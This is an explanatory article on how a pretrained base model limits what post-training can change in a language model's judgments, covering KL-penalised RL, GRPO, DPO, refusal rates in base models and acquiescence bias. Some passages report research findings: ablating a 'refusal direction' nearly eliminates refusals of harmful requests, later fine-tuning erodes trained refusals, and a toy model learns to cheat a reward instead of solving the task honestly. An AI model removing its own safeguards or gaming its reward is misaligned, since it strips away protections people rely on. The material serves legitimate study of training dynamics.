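# How the pretrained base model limits what post-training can change in a language model's judgments

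## From base model to assistant

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers turn it into an assistant like ChatGPT or Claude in two phases. In *pretraining*, the network learns to continue text from a very large body of writing, which produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, developers teach the base model to act as an assistant, using example conversations, comparisons between answers, and rewards. People can then ask the assistant for judgments, such as whether an act is acceptable or a statement is false. The evidence is mixed on how much post-training determines those judgments and how much the base model fixes them beforehand.

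### Continuing text

The pieces of text, called *tokens*, are words, parts of words or single characters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the probability of a passage as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. Training lowers a number called the loss, which the book defines for each token as −ln P(the token that came next). If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.01 it is 4.6. This objective distinguishes a true sentence from a false one, or an answer from another question, only by how often each follows that kind of text in the training data.

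A base model's output can look odd. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained assistant, replied to the same words with only Bush's name and dates of office. Both outputs contain the right answer. *How language models are trained* (2026), a demonstration from the University of New Mexico, gave the base model Ministral-3-8B-Base an instruction to list three causes of World War I. The model produced what looked like a page from a homework-help site, including user IDs and timestamps.

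### The stages of training

Many developers now add a phase called *midtraining* between pretraining and post-training, though the term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any intermediate phase that trains on more specialized text, such as code and math, mixed with general text. This phase is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training.

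Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, but the data are conversations with markers showing whose turn it is, and developers compute the loss only on the answers.

Most recipes (a *recipe* is the data, methods and order of stages in one post-training run) then go beyond imitation. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model samples its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a math answer is correct, or from a *reward model*, a separate network that developers train on human or AI preferences to score answers. RL on preferences usually includes a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the model's answer probabilities move away from those of a reference model, often a saved copy of the starting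 point. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on pairs of answers without a reward model, making the preferred answer more likely relative to a frozen reference model.

Training on preference pairs can improve a model even when imitating the preferred answers makes it worse. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) took a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model after SFT and trained it further to imitate answers from the larger Qwen3 32B. Its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used DPO to train the model to prefer those answers over worse ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, the score rose to 72.9.

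The stages differ enormously in size. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, collected the token counts that the developers of two open models reported:

| Stage | Olmo 3 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 8 trillion |
| Midtraining, including long documents | 150 billion | 3.2 trillion |
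| Post-training | 45 billion | 37.5 billion |
| Post-training as a share of the total | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Training the Instruct version of Olmo 3 took about 2.15 million prompts for SFT and 260,000 for DPO, and training the reasoning version took about 100,000 for RL. InstructGPT, whose recipe was standard when ChatGPT came out, used only around 10,000 examples for SFT, by Lambert's account, and around 100,000 prompts each for the reward model and for RL.

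Tokens are a poor measure of effort, though. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Post-training took nine of those days, partly because the team ran each stage several times with different settings. A count of prompts also leaves out the answers the model writes during RL.

The table shows that post-training uses under one percent of the data, but this doesn't settle how much it can change a model's judgments. The small share fits the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that post-training mostly selects a format. Vergara-Browne and colleagues made the idea precise by estimating the length of the shortest program that adapts a given model to a task. For some of their math, translation and instruction-following tasks, 151 kilobytes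 were enough for strong performance. This is good evidence about skills, but for judgments it could support either conclusion. If so little information can bring out a skill, a modest amount might also change a judgment, and Olmo 3's post-training data come to 180 gigabytes.

### Reading a judgment

A *judgment*, in the sense that researchers can measure, is a model's verdict on a question with opposite answers. Suppose a customer receives ten dollars too much in change, notices, and keeps it. Is that acceptable, yes or no? At the point where the answer is due, the model assigns a probability to every token, "yes" and "no" among them. The *log-odds* put the two into one number:

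log-odds = ln( P(yes) / P(no) )

Log-odds of zero mean no preference, positive log-odds mean the model leans towards "yes", and negative log-odds mean it leans towards "no". If model A gives "yes" a probability of 0.40 and "no" 0.60, and model B gives them 0.02 and 0.98, the log-odds are −0.41 for A and −3.89 for B. When each model writes its more probable answer, both write "no", so their answers don't show that A is nearly indifferent and B is nearly certain.

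The loss matters most when someone wants to know what training did. Suppose training adds 2 to both models' log-odds of "yes". Model A's probability of "yes" rises to 0.83, and its written answer changes to "yes". Model B's rises to 0.13, and it still writes "no". A researcher who compared written answers would report that the training worked on A and failed on B, although it shifted both log-odds by the same amount. Measuring the change in percentage points would also make the training look more effective on A, with a rise of 43 points compared with 11 for B. Cases like B's are common. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, 59 percent of the test cases had a probability of "acceptable" below 0.1.

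Repeated sampling can show how strongly a model leans toward an answer, but it takes many samples. Twenty answers drawn from model B would all be "no" about two-thirds of the time. Reading the probabilities gives the whole distribution in one pass, which is why *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) uses them for ratings from 0 to 5 when the provider exposes them. For someone who wants to know how often users will get a bad answer, plain probability is a more useful scale than log-odds.

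In practice, P(yes) is the sum of several tokens' probabilities, because "Yes", "yes" and the same word after a space are different tokens. *Rule vs. Consequence* adds up four tokens for each answer, including "Acceptable" for yes and "Unacceptable" for no. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) also counts versions that end in a period or a new line. It warns that these strings overlap, so the total is a relative score, not a true probability.

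The *readout*, the process that turns information inside the model into an answer, adds its own errors. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the first-token probabilities and the written answer disagreed on more than 60 percent of one subjective dataset, and the written answer was more robust. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) is more reassuring and treats written ratings as a close but imperfect measure of a model's judgment. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) points out that a model can also favor the word "no" regardless of the question. Subtracting the log-odds before training from the log-odds after removes this preference only if training leaves it unchanged.

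### Getting an answer out of a base model

Log-odds mean little when neither "yes" nor "no" is a likely continuation. This problem doesn't arise with models that follow the instruction. When *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) asked for HIGH or LOW, those two answers together received at least 99.9 percent of the probability on average in every model. But a base model given only a question may continue with another question or a forum thread instead of an answer.

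Researchers therefore put a few solved examples before the question (*few-shot* prompting) instead of giving the question alone (*zero-shot* prompting). In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), base models got three question-answer pairs, while their instruction-tuned versions got the ordinary chat format with no examples. The aim was to separate a failure to follow instructions from a failure at the task itself. But the two models then receive different prompts, and the examples can bias the result. If all three sample answers are "no", for instance, the model may be more likely to answer "no" again. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem in its main test of 41 models by not asking a question. It gives the model a story that stops just before a location is named, then compares the probabilities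 of, say, "box" and "basket".

Base models differ a good deal in how much they need the examples. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) scores base models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and counts a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is right. Llama-3B solved 57 percent without examples and 74 percent with them, while Qwen3-8B solved 98 percent without them and 93 percent with them. The layout of the prompt can be enough without any examples. In the blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24* (2025), the very small Qwen3-0.6B-Base gives a passable chat answer about reality and fiction when the prompt is laid out as a transcript between a user and a bot.

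### Three questions in one phrase

The phrase "the base constrains the outcome" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

Before post-training, a base model already gives each answer some probability, called its *prior*, which a researcher can measure on a single model. To compare how far the same training moves different models, a researcher has to apply one recipe to several base models. A base model whose judgment changes less than the others' shows *resistance*. To find out whether the change survives later training, a researcher has to train the model again on other data and repeat the measurement.

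Models A and B show how easily the effect of a base model's starting point can be confused with resistance to training. B still writes "no" after training even though it showed no resistance, so its base constrained the outcome only through the starting point.

Studies of real models also give mixed results. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed 29 models from base to release and recorded the questions on which each one caved, meaning that it dropped its verdict when the user stated the opposite opinion. The base models caved on a very different set of questions from the finished models (a median similarity of 0.03, on a scale where the finished model scores 1). The total amount of caving rose in some models and fell in others, with a median change of 0.11. This suggests that post-training decides where a model caves. There is more continuity inside the network.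 *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) compared the pattern across attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, on moral test pairs before and after instruction tuning. The correlation was 0.88 to 0.96 in six base models and 0.78 in a seventh. Seven models are few, and the two studies measure different things, but together they suggest that much of a model's internal workings can stay the same while its answers change.

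The base model's influence matters for different reasons to different parties. A company choosing a base model needs to know how far its safety data will shift each candidate's judgments. If the data shift one candidate half as far as another, the company will need more data or a different base. A developer that releases its weights has to consider how later training by strangers could change those judgments. When an auditor sees a finished assistant answer "no", the answer may come from a strong prior that post-training hardly changed, or from a post-training recipe that would have produced it on any base. These cases call for different remedies, and it is hard to tell which one applies without access to the base model.

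### What a released base model has already read

Even when the base model is available, comparing it with the assistant may not isolate the effects of post-training. Strictly, a base model has had no training to act as an assistant, but developers often use the name for a model released after midtraining, and midtraining data often include instructions with answers. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a final trillion tokens for the Nemotron-4 models that included a small portion of question-and-answer alignment examples.

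Olmo 3 is the best-documented case, because its developers published everything. Of the 100 billion tokens in its midtraining mix, 6.1 billion were instruction data and about 8.3 billion were synthetic "thinking traces", step-by-step reasoning written by other models. Ettinger and colleagues removed the special markers for conversation turns because models trained with the markers kept printing them, and in one test the GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0. They kept the content because, in a trial with an intermediate mix, it raised scores on every group of base-model benchmarks, including math, which rose from 43.1 to 48.7. Part of the instruction data came from the Tülu 3 collection, which includes safety prompts, so the Olmo 3 base model was probably trained on an assistant's refusals before post-training began. Some released base models already refuse harmful requests.

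Similar data might explain why Qwen3-8B handles bare questions so well, but this is a guess because its developers have not released the training data. By contrast, according to a talk summary from AI Engineer (2026), the developers of MAI-Thinking-1 excluded synthetic data and the output of other language models, and even filtered such text out of web pages.

Researchers who compare a model before and after post-training therefore tend to attribute some effects of assistant-style data to the base model. The label "base" does not establish that a model was trained only on pretraining data. Sometimes the comparison is impossible because no base model has been released, as Ettinger and colleagues note of Qwen 3 32B.

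## How the base model enters the training objective

The base model affects reinforcement learning in two ways. When a recipe includes a KL penalty, the best result that training can reach depends on the base model's probabilities. Those probabilities also determine which answers the model produces during training, and RL can reward only those answers. The second effect is probably more important in many current recipes, because their KL penalties are weak.

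### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take one prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to answer y, π(y) the probability under the model in training, and r(y) the answer's reward. Training tries to maximize

average of r(y) under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under π₀. The number β is the weight of the penalty.

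*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the derivation adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β [ ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1 ] + λ = 0

Solving for ln π(y) gives ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Exponentiating both sides gives the optimum:

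π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. π* is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) shows this by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero only when the two are equal.

SFT usually comes before RL, so π₀ is usually the model after SFT, and the prior in the formula is what remains of the base model's preferences.

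Some papers use β for the inverse of the penalty's weight. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) weights the penalty by 1/β, so its optimum contains exp(β × r) and a large β means a weak penalty. Its formula for the reward implied by the difference between two models multiplies the log-ratio by β, though under this convention it should divide by β. Multiplying instead of dividing changes the scale of the scores but not their order.

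### Why log-odds add

Dividing π*(yes) by π*(no) cancels Z. Taking logarithms then gives

trained log-odds = base log-odds + (r(yes) − r(no)) / β

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) state this result for any pair of answers. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat.

Suppose two base models, C and D, judge the same proposal. C rejects it with probability 0.95 and D with probability 0.60. Accepting earns a reward of 1, rejecting earns 0, and β is 0.5, so training adds 2 nats to each model's log-odds of accepting.

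| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rejecting, before | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Log-odds of accepting, before | −2.94 | −0.41 |
| Log-odds of accepting, after | −0.94 | 1.59 |
| Probability of rejecting, after | 0.72 | 0.17 |

D's verdict flips but C's does not, as with models A and B earlier. The two answers become equally likely when β equals the reward difference divided by the prior's log-odds against accepting. With a reward difference of 1, D's verdict flips at any β below about 2.5, while C's flips only below 0.34. Between those values, the same recipe would produce opposite verdicts in the two models.

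If two answers earn the same reward, the added term is zero and the base model's odds between them stay the same at any β. For instance, a reward that checks only the verdict doesn't change the odds between two justifications for the same verdict. A developer who knows the base model's probabilities can cancel their effect, though. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of each good but unlikely answer by β times how far its log-probability under the base model falls below that of a more likely good answer. This makes the good answers equally probable at the optimum.

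### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and the trained model is the posterior. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior log-odds are likewise the prior log-odds plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A shift of 2 nats corresponds to evidence that is 7.4 times as likely if accepting is right as if rejecting is right. C and D receive the same evidence, but C's prior is strong enough to outweigh it.

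On this reading, the penalty preserves the prior's influence. Without it, the optimum puts all the probability on the answers with the highest reward, and the prior matters only when answers tie. But the analogy is loose in that the data determine the strength of the evidence in ordinary inference, whereas in RL the developer sets it by choosing β. Korbak and colleagues also call their account preliminary. It does not explain, for example, why average reward in some experiments rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

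The values of β used in practice make the evidence very strong. Vojnovic and Yun's *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) gives 0.04 as the default in TRL, Hugging Face's training library. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.04 in some experiments and 0.001 in others. With a reward difference of 1, a β of 0.04 adds 25 nats of evidence. If the base model accepted the proposal once in a billion times, the optimal trained model would accept it about 99 percent of the time. With a β this small, C's prior of 0.95 would hardly matter if training always reached the optimum.

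### RL needs an example of success

Training often stops well short of the optimum, and one reason is that RL learns from the model's own samples. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a widely used RL method, draws a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers in a group reject the proposal, they all earn the same reward, so each reward minus the average is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and implementations set the advantages to zero by convention, so the group contributes no gradient from the reward. *ExTra* (2026) points out that a KL penalty, if there is one, still acts on such a group. The penalty only pulls the model back towards the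 reference model.

A group of eight contains at least one acceptance with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸, where p is the model's acceptance rate. About 15 percent of groups contain one when p is 0.02, and about 94 percent do when p is 0.30.

Bay and Yearick (2026) showed in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that when rewards are 0 or 1, the size of GRPO's update from a group is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. One acceptance in eight gives 0.33, and an even split gives the maximum of 0.5. Averaged over all possible groups, including silent ones, where every answer gets the same reward, the value is about 0.05 at an acceptance rate of 0.02 and 0.41 at 0.30. The same training therefore starts with updates that are, on average, about eight times as large for the more accepting model. Silent groups are common in practice. On Big-Math, a set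 of 215,608 math problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put their share at 44 percent for groups of eight, counting both all-right and all-wrong groups.

Developers can work around this by sampling more. *DAPO* (2025) discards groups with equal rewards and keeps sampling until the batch is filled with groups that have mixed rewards. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that, at an acceptance rate of p, it takes an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 answers to see both an accepted and a rejected one. That comes to 50 answers at an acceptance rate of 0.02 and fewer than 4 at 0.30. RL therefore requires more sampling when the prior is low, but it can still succeed as long as the prior is above zero.

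In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested this in a puzzle world where they knew the prior exactly. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a different tool, such as a hammer, works. If the key is reliable, switching to the hammer after two failures is the better choice. The researchers varied how often the training games showed this switch, then ran RL with no KL penalty.

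Nine of 10 runs with small groups learned the switch when it appeared in 1 in 23 of the relevant decisions. None of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in 1 in 232 or fewer. RL even cut the small probability that the base model had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key, which usually works.

Before training, the researchers used the base model to compute the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. This number predicted which runs would succeed. A run had a 10% chance of success with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that no earlier run had learned. Spending the budget on larger groups did not help. With the same 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded using groups of 4 or 16, and 1 of 10 succeeded using groups of 256.

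These models had at most 85 million parameters and a tiny vocabulary, and changes to the recipe moved the threshold even within the puzzle world, so the figure of 35 is unlikely to apply to a commercial model. The counting argument is more general because it follows from how group-relative training works, but that doesn't establish how much of RL's effect on reasoning in large models it explains.

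### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

SFT avoids the sampling problem because the training data supply the answer. The gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the answer's log-odds has size 1 − p, where p is the model's probability of giving that answer, so the gradient is largest when the answer is unlikely. A single example of accepting therefore produces a larger gradient in a model with an acceptance rate of 0.02 than in one with a rate of 0.30.

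DPO does not need samples from the model either, since the preference pairs can come from anywhere. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, give its loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻ as

−ln σ( β [ ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability, and π₀ is the frozen reference model. For a yes-or-no question, the expression in square brackets is simply the change in log-odds since training began. It starts at zero for every model, so the initial push is β/2 whatever the prior.

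The table compares the initial push on the log-odds of accepting. It treats the log-odds as a single adjustable number, even though a network's answers share weights. Learning rates differ between methods, so only values in the same row are comparable.

| Method | Acceptance rate 0.02 | Acceptance rate 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on an accepting answer | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| DPO with β = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
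| RL on the plain reward | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| GRPO with groups of eight | 0.05 | 0.41 |

The SFT and DPO losses also have different minima. Suppose 73 percent of the training examples favor accepting. The SFT loss is lowest when the model accepts with probability 0.73, whatever the base model's prior, so models C and D would both end up there. If instead 73 percent of DPO's comparisons favor accepting and β is 0.5, the loss is lowest when the log-odds of accepting are 2 nats above the base model's. C would then still reject with probability 0.72 and D with probability 0.17, exactly as under penalized RL. A model can therefore minimize the DPO loss and still usually give the answer that most of the comparisons marked as worse.

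In theory, then, SFT is the most direct way to overcome a strong prior. It also makes later RL easier. If SFT raises the acceptance rate from 0.02 to 0.30, groups with at least one acceptance become about six times as common. But real SFT data seldom contain the same question often enough to reach the minimum for that question, so the result depends a good deal on how the training generalizes.

### Where the formula stops applying

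The additive rule holds for one particular objective, and GRPO as developers usually run it has a different one. It divides rewards by their spread, and its usual estimate of the penalty has a different gradient from the KL divergence. Vojnovic and Yun solved the case of two possible answers. For groups of two and a reward that always favors accepting, training settles at

P(accept) = ½ [ 1 − β + √( (1 − β)² + 4βp₀ ) ]

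where p₀ is the reference model's acceptance rate. At β = 0.5, model C ends up rejecting with probability 0.45 and D with 0.24, so both verdicts flip. C's log-odds rise by 3.1 nats and D's by 1.6, which means that the model with the stronger prior moves further. At β = 0.04 both reject less than 4 percent of the time. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyzed GRPO with the exact KL penalty and found a rule closer to the additive one. Each round's log-odds of success are the reference model's log-odds plus a shift, but the shift depends on the current success rate and is larger when successes are rare or nearly universal.

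The effect of the KL penalty also depends on how engineers code it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four common ways of estimating the penalty and adding it to training, and only one gave the correct gradient on average. Another, which adds the plain log-ratio to the loss, has an average gradient of zero, so it does not systematically pull the model towards the reference. A training recipe can therefore include a KL penalty that does not keep the model close to its prior. The reference model can also change during training. In its experiments that train from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* penalizes distance from a recent snapshot of the model being trained. If every round reached its own optimum, the shifts would accumulate and the original prior would matter less and less.

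Some recipes have no penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a recipe whose developers dropped the penalty because the reference model did not fit in the memory of their two GPUs. Without the penalty, the prior affects only the path and speed of training, so the result depends on when training stops. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a July 2026 blog post, the push on each answer is its probability times its advantage. In one example, a model can solve a task honestly, which works 80 percent of the time, or cheat, which always works. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest solution first but switches to cheating with enough further training.

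The same update rule shows how a prior can be mistaken for resistance. Suppose C and D train without a penalty, with the same reward for accepting, and both runs stop when D has gained 2 nats. C has then gained about 0.6, and its probability of rejecting has fallen from 0.95 to 0.91. C meets the definition of resistance, although the two models differ only in where they started. Researchers would have to rule out this explanation before concluding that a model has elasticity, a tendency to return towards its pretraining. But the result depends on the idealization. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies other idealized dynamics, in which the log-ratio of two answers changes linearly, and C and D would shift by the same amount in the same time.

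Stopping training early can also replace a KL penalty. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the KL divergence reaches a set threshold. In work it cites, models trained with the penalty scored higher on the measured reward at the same KL divergence from the reference model, but no higher on the true reward that the measured reward was meant to approximate.

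The formula also assumes that the network can represent any set of probabilities, which is a much safer assumption for a one-word verdict than for a long answer. The formula's optimum keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among all the correct answers, and for long answers these may be too complicated for the network to reproduce. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, when the penalty is weak, training then tends to concentrate on one correct answer instead, because this is easy and earns nearly the full reward.

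The formula's most serious gap concerns prompts outside the training set. It treats each prompt separately, so the model should keep its prior on any prompt that earns no reward. But a network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on some can change its behavior on others. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw this help in one run, where the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the puzzle's rules. Its probability of switching tools on that rule still rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned the general habit of switching on the other rules.

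Lu and colleagues found the opposite with refusals. They trained 1-billion-parameter models with SFT that included refusing harmful requests, then with DPO on 60,000 general preference pairs. After DPO, refusals of harmful requests fell by 24 to 32 percentage points, depending on the text used at the end of pretraining. RL on finding greatest common divisors also reduced refusals, even with a KL penalty for diverging from the SFT model. That penalty applies only to changes on the arithmetic prompts used in training, so it does not directly protect judgments about anything else.

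## Default answers a base model already has

How far post-training has to move a judgment depends on where the base model starts. Several base models often refuse harmful requests, although many researchers assumed that models learn to do this only in post-training, because a base model just continues text. On moral yes-or-no questions, however, post-training seems to add most of the tendency to answer "no".

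### Refusals before post-training

In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat version of each. On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the requests and the chat versions refused 90 percent. The researchers formatted each request as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and had the model write the reply using the most probable token at every step. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

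The conversational layout probably explains part of the result. A base model predicts what comes next in a transcript, and the assistant in a transcript might well decline a harmful request. If the transcript presented the speaker as a villain's henchman, the most likely reply would probably be different. Pythia 12B, an older base model with public training data, refused 13 percent of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the two speakers, and all of them when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite. A refusal rate like 48 percent therefore holds only for the prompts that produced it.

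The refusal rate is also uncertain because the scoring counts "I cannot" as a refusal whether the rest of the sentence objects to the request or says the model is unable to help. LLaMA 1 often gave the second kind of reply, saying that it did not understand or did not know how. The researchers' best guess was that it did so because such sentences are very common on the internet. The phrase list can also miss refusals in unusual wording, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The difference between objection and inability doesn't matter for predicting whether the model will help, but a claim of inability is poor evidence that the base model treats the request as wrong.

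An increase from 48 to 90 percent is a shift of 2.3 nats in log-odds. The same shift would raise Pythia's refusal rate from 13 percent to only 59 percent, so much of a chat model's 90 percent refusal rate can depend on its base model.

### Assistant-written text in pretraining data

One objection is that the pretraining data for these base models already contained assistants' refusals. Qwen's developers pretrained Qwen2 partly on instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models. They have disclosed less about Qwen 1.5, the version tested, but may have done something similar. Web text collected after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may also contain its refusals, because people posted so many of its replies online.

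Gemma 2's developers filtered its pretraining data to reduce unwanted or unsafe text. Such filtering can make a model more likely to refuse, even if it adds no refusals to the data. Suppose the data contains 100 harmful requests, of which 90 get a helpful reply and 10 get a refusal. If a filter removes 80 of the helpful replies and none of the refusals, half of the remaining replies are refusals. The pretraining loss on these replies is then lowest when the model refuses with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1.

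Assistant replies that leaked into the training text can't explain all of the refusals. The best evidence is LLaMA 1, which refused about half of the requests even though its training text predates ChatGPT. Pythia's training text also predates ChatGPT.

Text from AI assistants in the pretraining data may explain the style of base models' refusals. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 often refused much as a chat model would, while LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt. Vicuna, the chat version of LLaMA 1, gave long, moralizing explanations. Models may learn from ordinary web text to decline, often by saying they are unable to help, and from assistants' text to decline on principle. But this comparison covers only three base models, and LLaMA 1 was also less capable than the other two. It sometimes just repeated the instruction, so its odd refusals may be due to its weaker abilities rather than to having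 less assistant text in its training data.

### The direction behind refusal

Studies of the networks' internals also suggest that post-training builds on something already there. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. At every token, a network computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers averaged the activations on harmful instructions, subtracted the average on harmless ones, and called the result the refusal direction. They could then remove this direction from any activation x:

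x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ · x)

Here r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and the dot product measures how much of that direction x contains. Removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests in Llama 3 8B Instruct from 95 percent to 1 percent. Adding it increased refusals. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga.

Arditi and colleagues then looked for the chat models' refusal directions in four of the corresponding base models. As in the chat models, the base models' activations lined up with the direction much more on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. The researchers concluded that safety training repurposes an existing representation. They also wrote that base models do not refuse harmful requests, which the 48 percent result contradicts. The prompts may account for the disagreement, because Arditi and colleagues gave their base models the bare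 instruction, and a base model is less likely to write an assistant's reply when it has no conversation to continue.

The measurement on base models shows that the network represents harmful and harmless requests differently, but not whether this difference causes refusals. The 2024 test of three base models examined causation by changing the activations. Adding the refusal direction raised the base models' refusals of harmful requests above 88 percent. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, which suggests that post-training strengthened a mechanism those models already used. Removing it did not have this effect in LLaMA 1, so post-training may have changed more in that model.

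Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found less continuity. They extracted a refusal direction separately from the base and post-trained versions of models in four families, again including Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. The two directions differed. The post-trained model's direction could steer the base model, but the base model's direction had little effect on the post-trained one.

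This is compatible with the finding of Arditi and colleagues, who looked for the chat model's direction in the base model but did not try the reverse. A base model can respond to the direction its chat version uses even if its own strongest contrast between harmful and harmless requests is a different direction. A different direction also need not mean a different refusal rate, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) describes several distinct directions that produce the same rate of refusal in different styles.

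Judgments of truth seem to carry over more completely. Du and colleagues found that the direction separating true from false statements was very similar before and after post-training and worked in both versions. To map where the network stores a fact, they copied activations from a true statement, such as one placing Paris in France, into a false one placing Seattle there, and measured how each replacement changed the log-odds of "TRUE". The maps for Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The base model therefore plausibly constrains verdicts of true and false more than it constrains refusals. Still, an assistant can store a fact in the same place as its base model and give a different answer.

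### Leaning towards "no"

A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model will answer "no" to a moral question, because refusing to help is different from judging an act unacceptable. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five post-trained models for *acquiescence*, the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey states. Braun took questions from nine tasks on legal texts and asked each one neutrally ("Valid" or "Void"?) and in yes-or-no forms such as "Is this clause valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

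The models were not biased toward agreeing. In English, they answered "no" to the plain yes-or-no question 31 to 203 percent more often than they chose the equivalent option in the neutral question. Braun concludes that the models favor the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

The published counts fit a different conclusion better. The table shows these counts as the share of 3,394 English answers that reject the statement, for instance by calling a clause void.

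| Model | Neutral choice | "Is it…?" | "Do you agree…?" | "Do you disagree…?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 57% |

In the last column, a model rejects the statement by answering "yes". A model that favored the word "no" would therefore reject less often there than under the neutral wording, but all five models reject more often. Braun concluded that the models favor "no" because he compared the "no" answers to "Do you disagree…?" with the neutral rejections, although "no" accepts the statement in that form. A general tendency to reject statements fits all the columns. The double negative may also have caused errors, and Braun tried only one prompt for each form. Since all five models had been through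 post-training, the study can't show whether the tendency came from the base model or from post-training.

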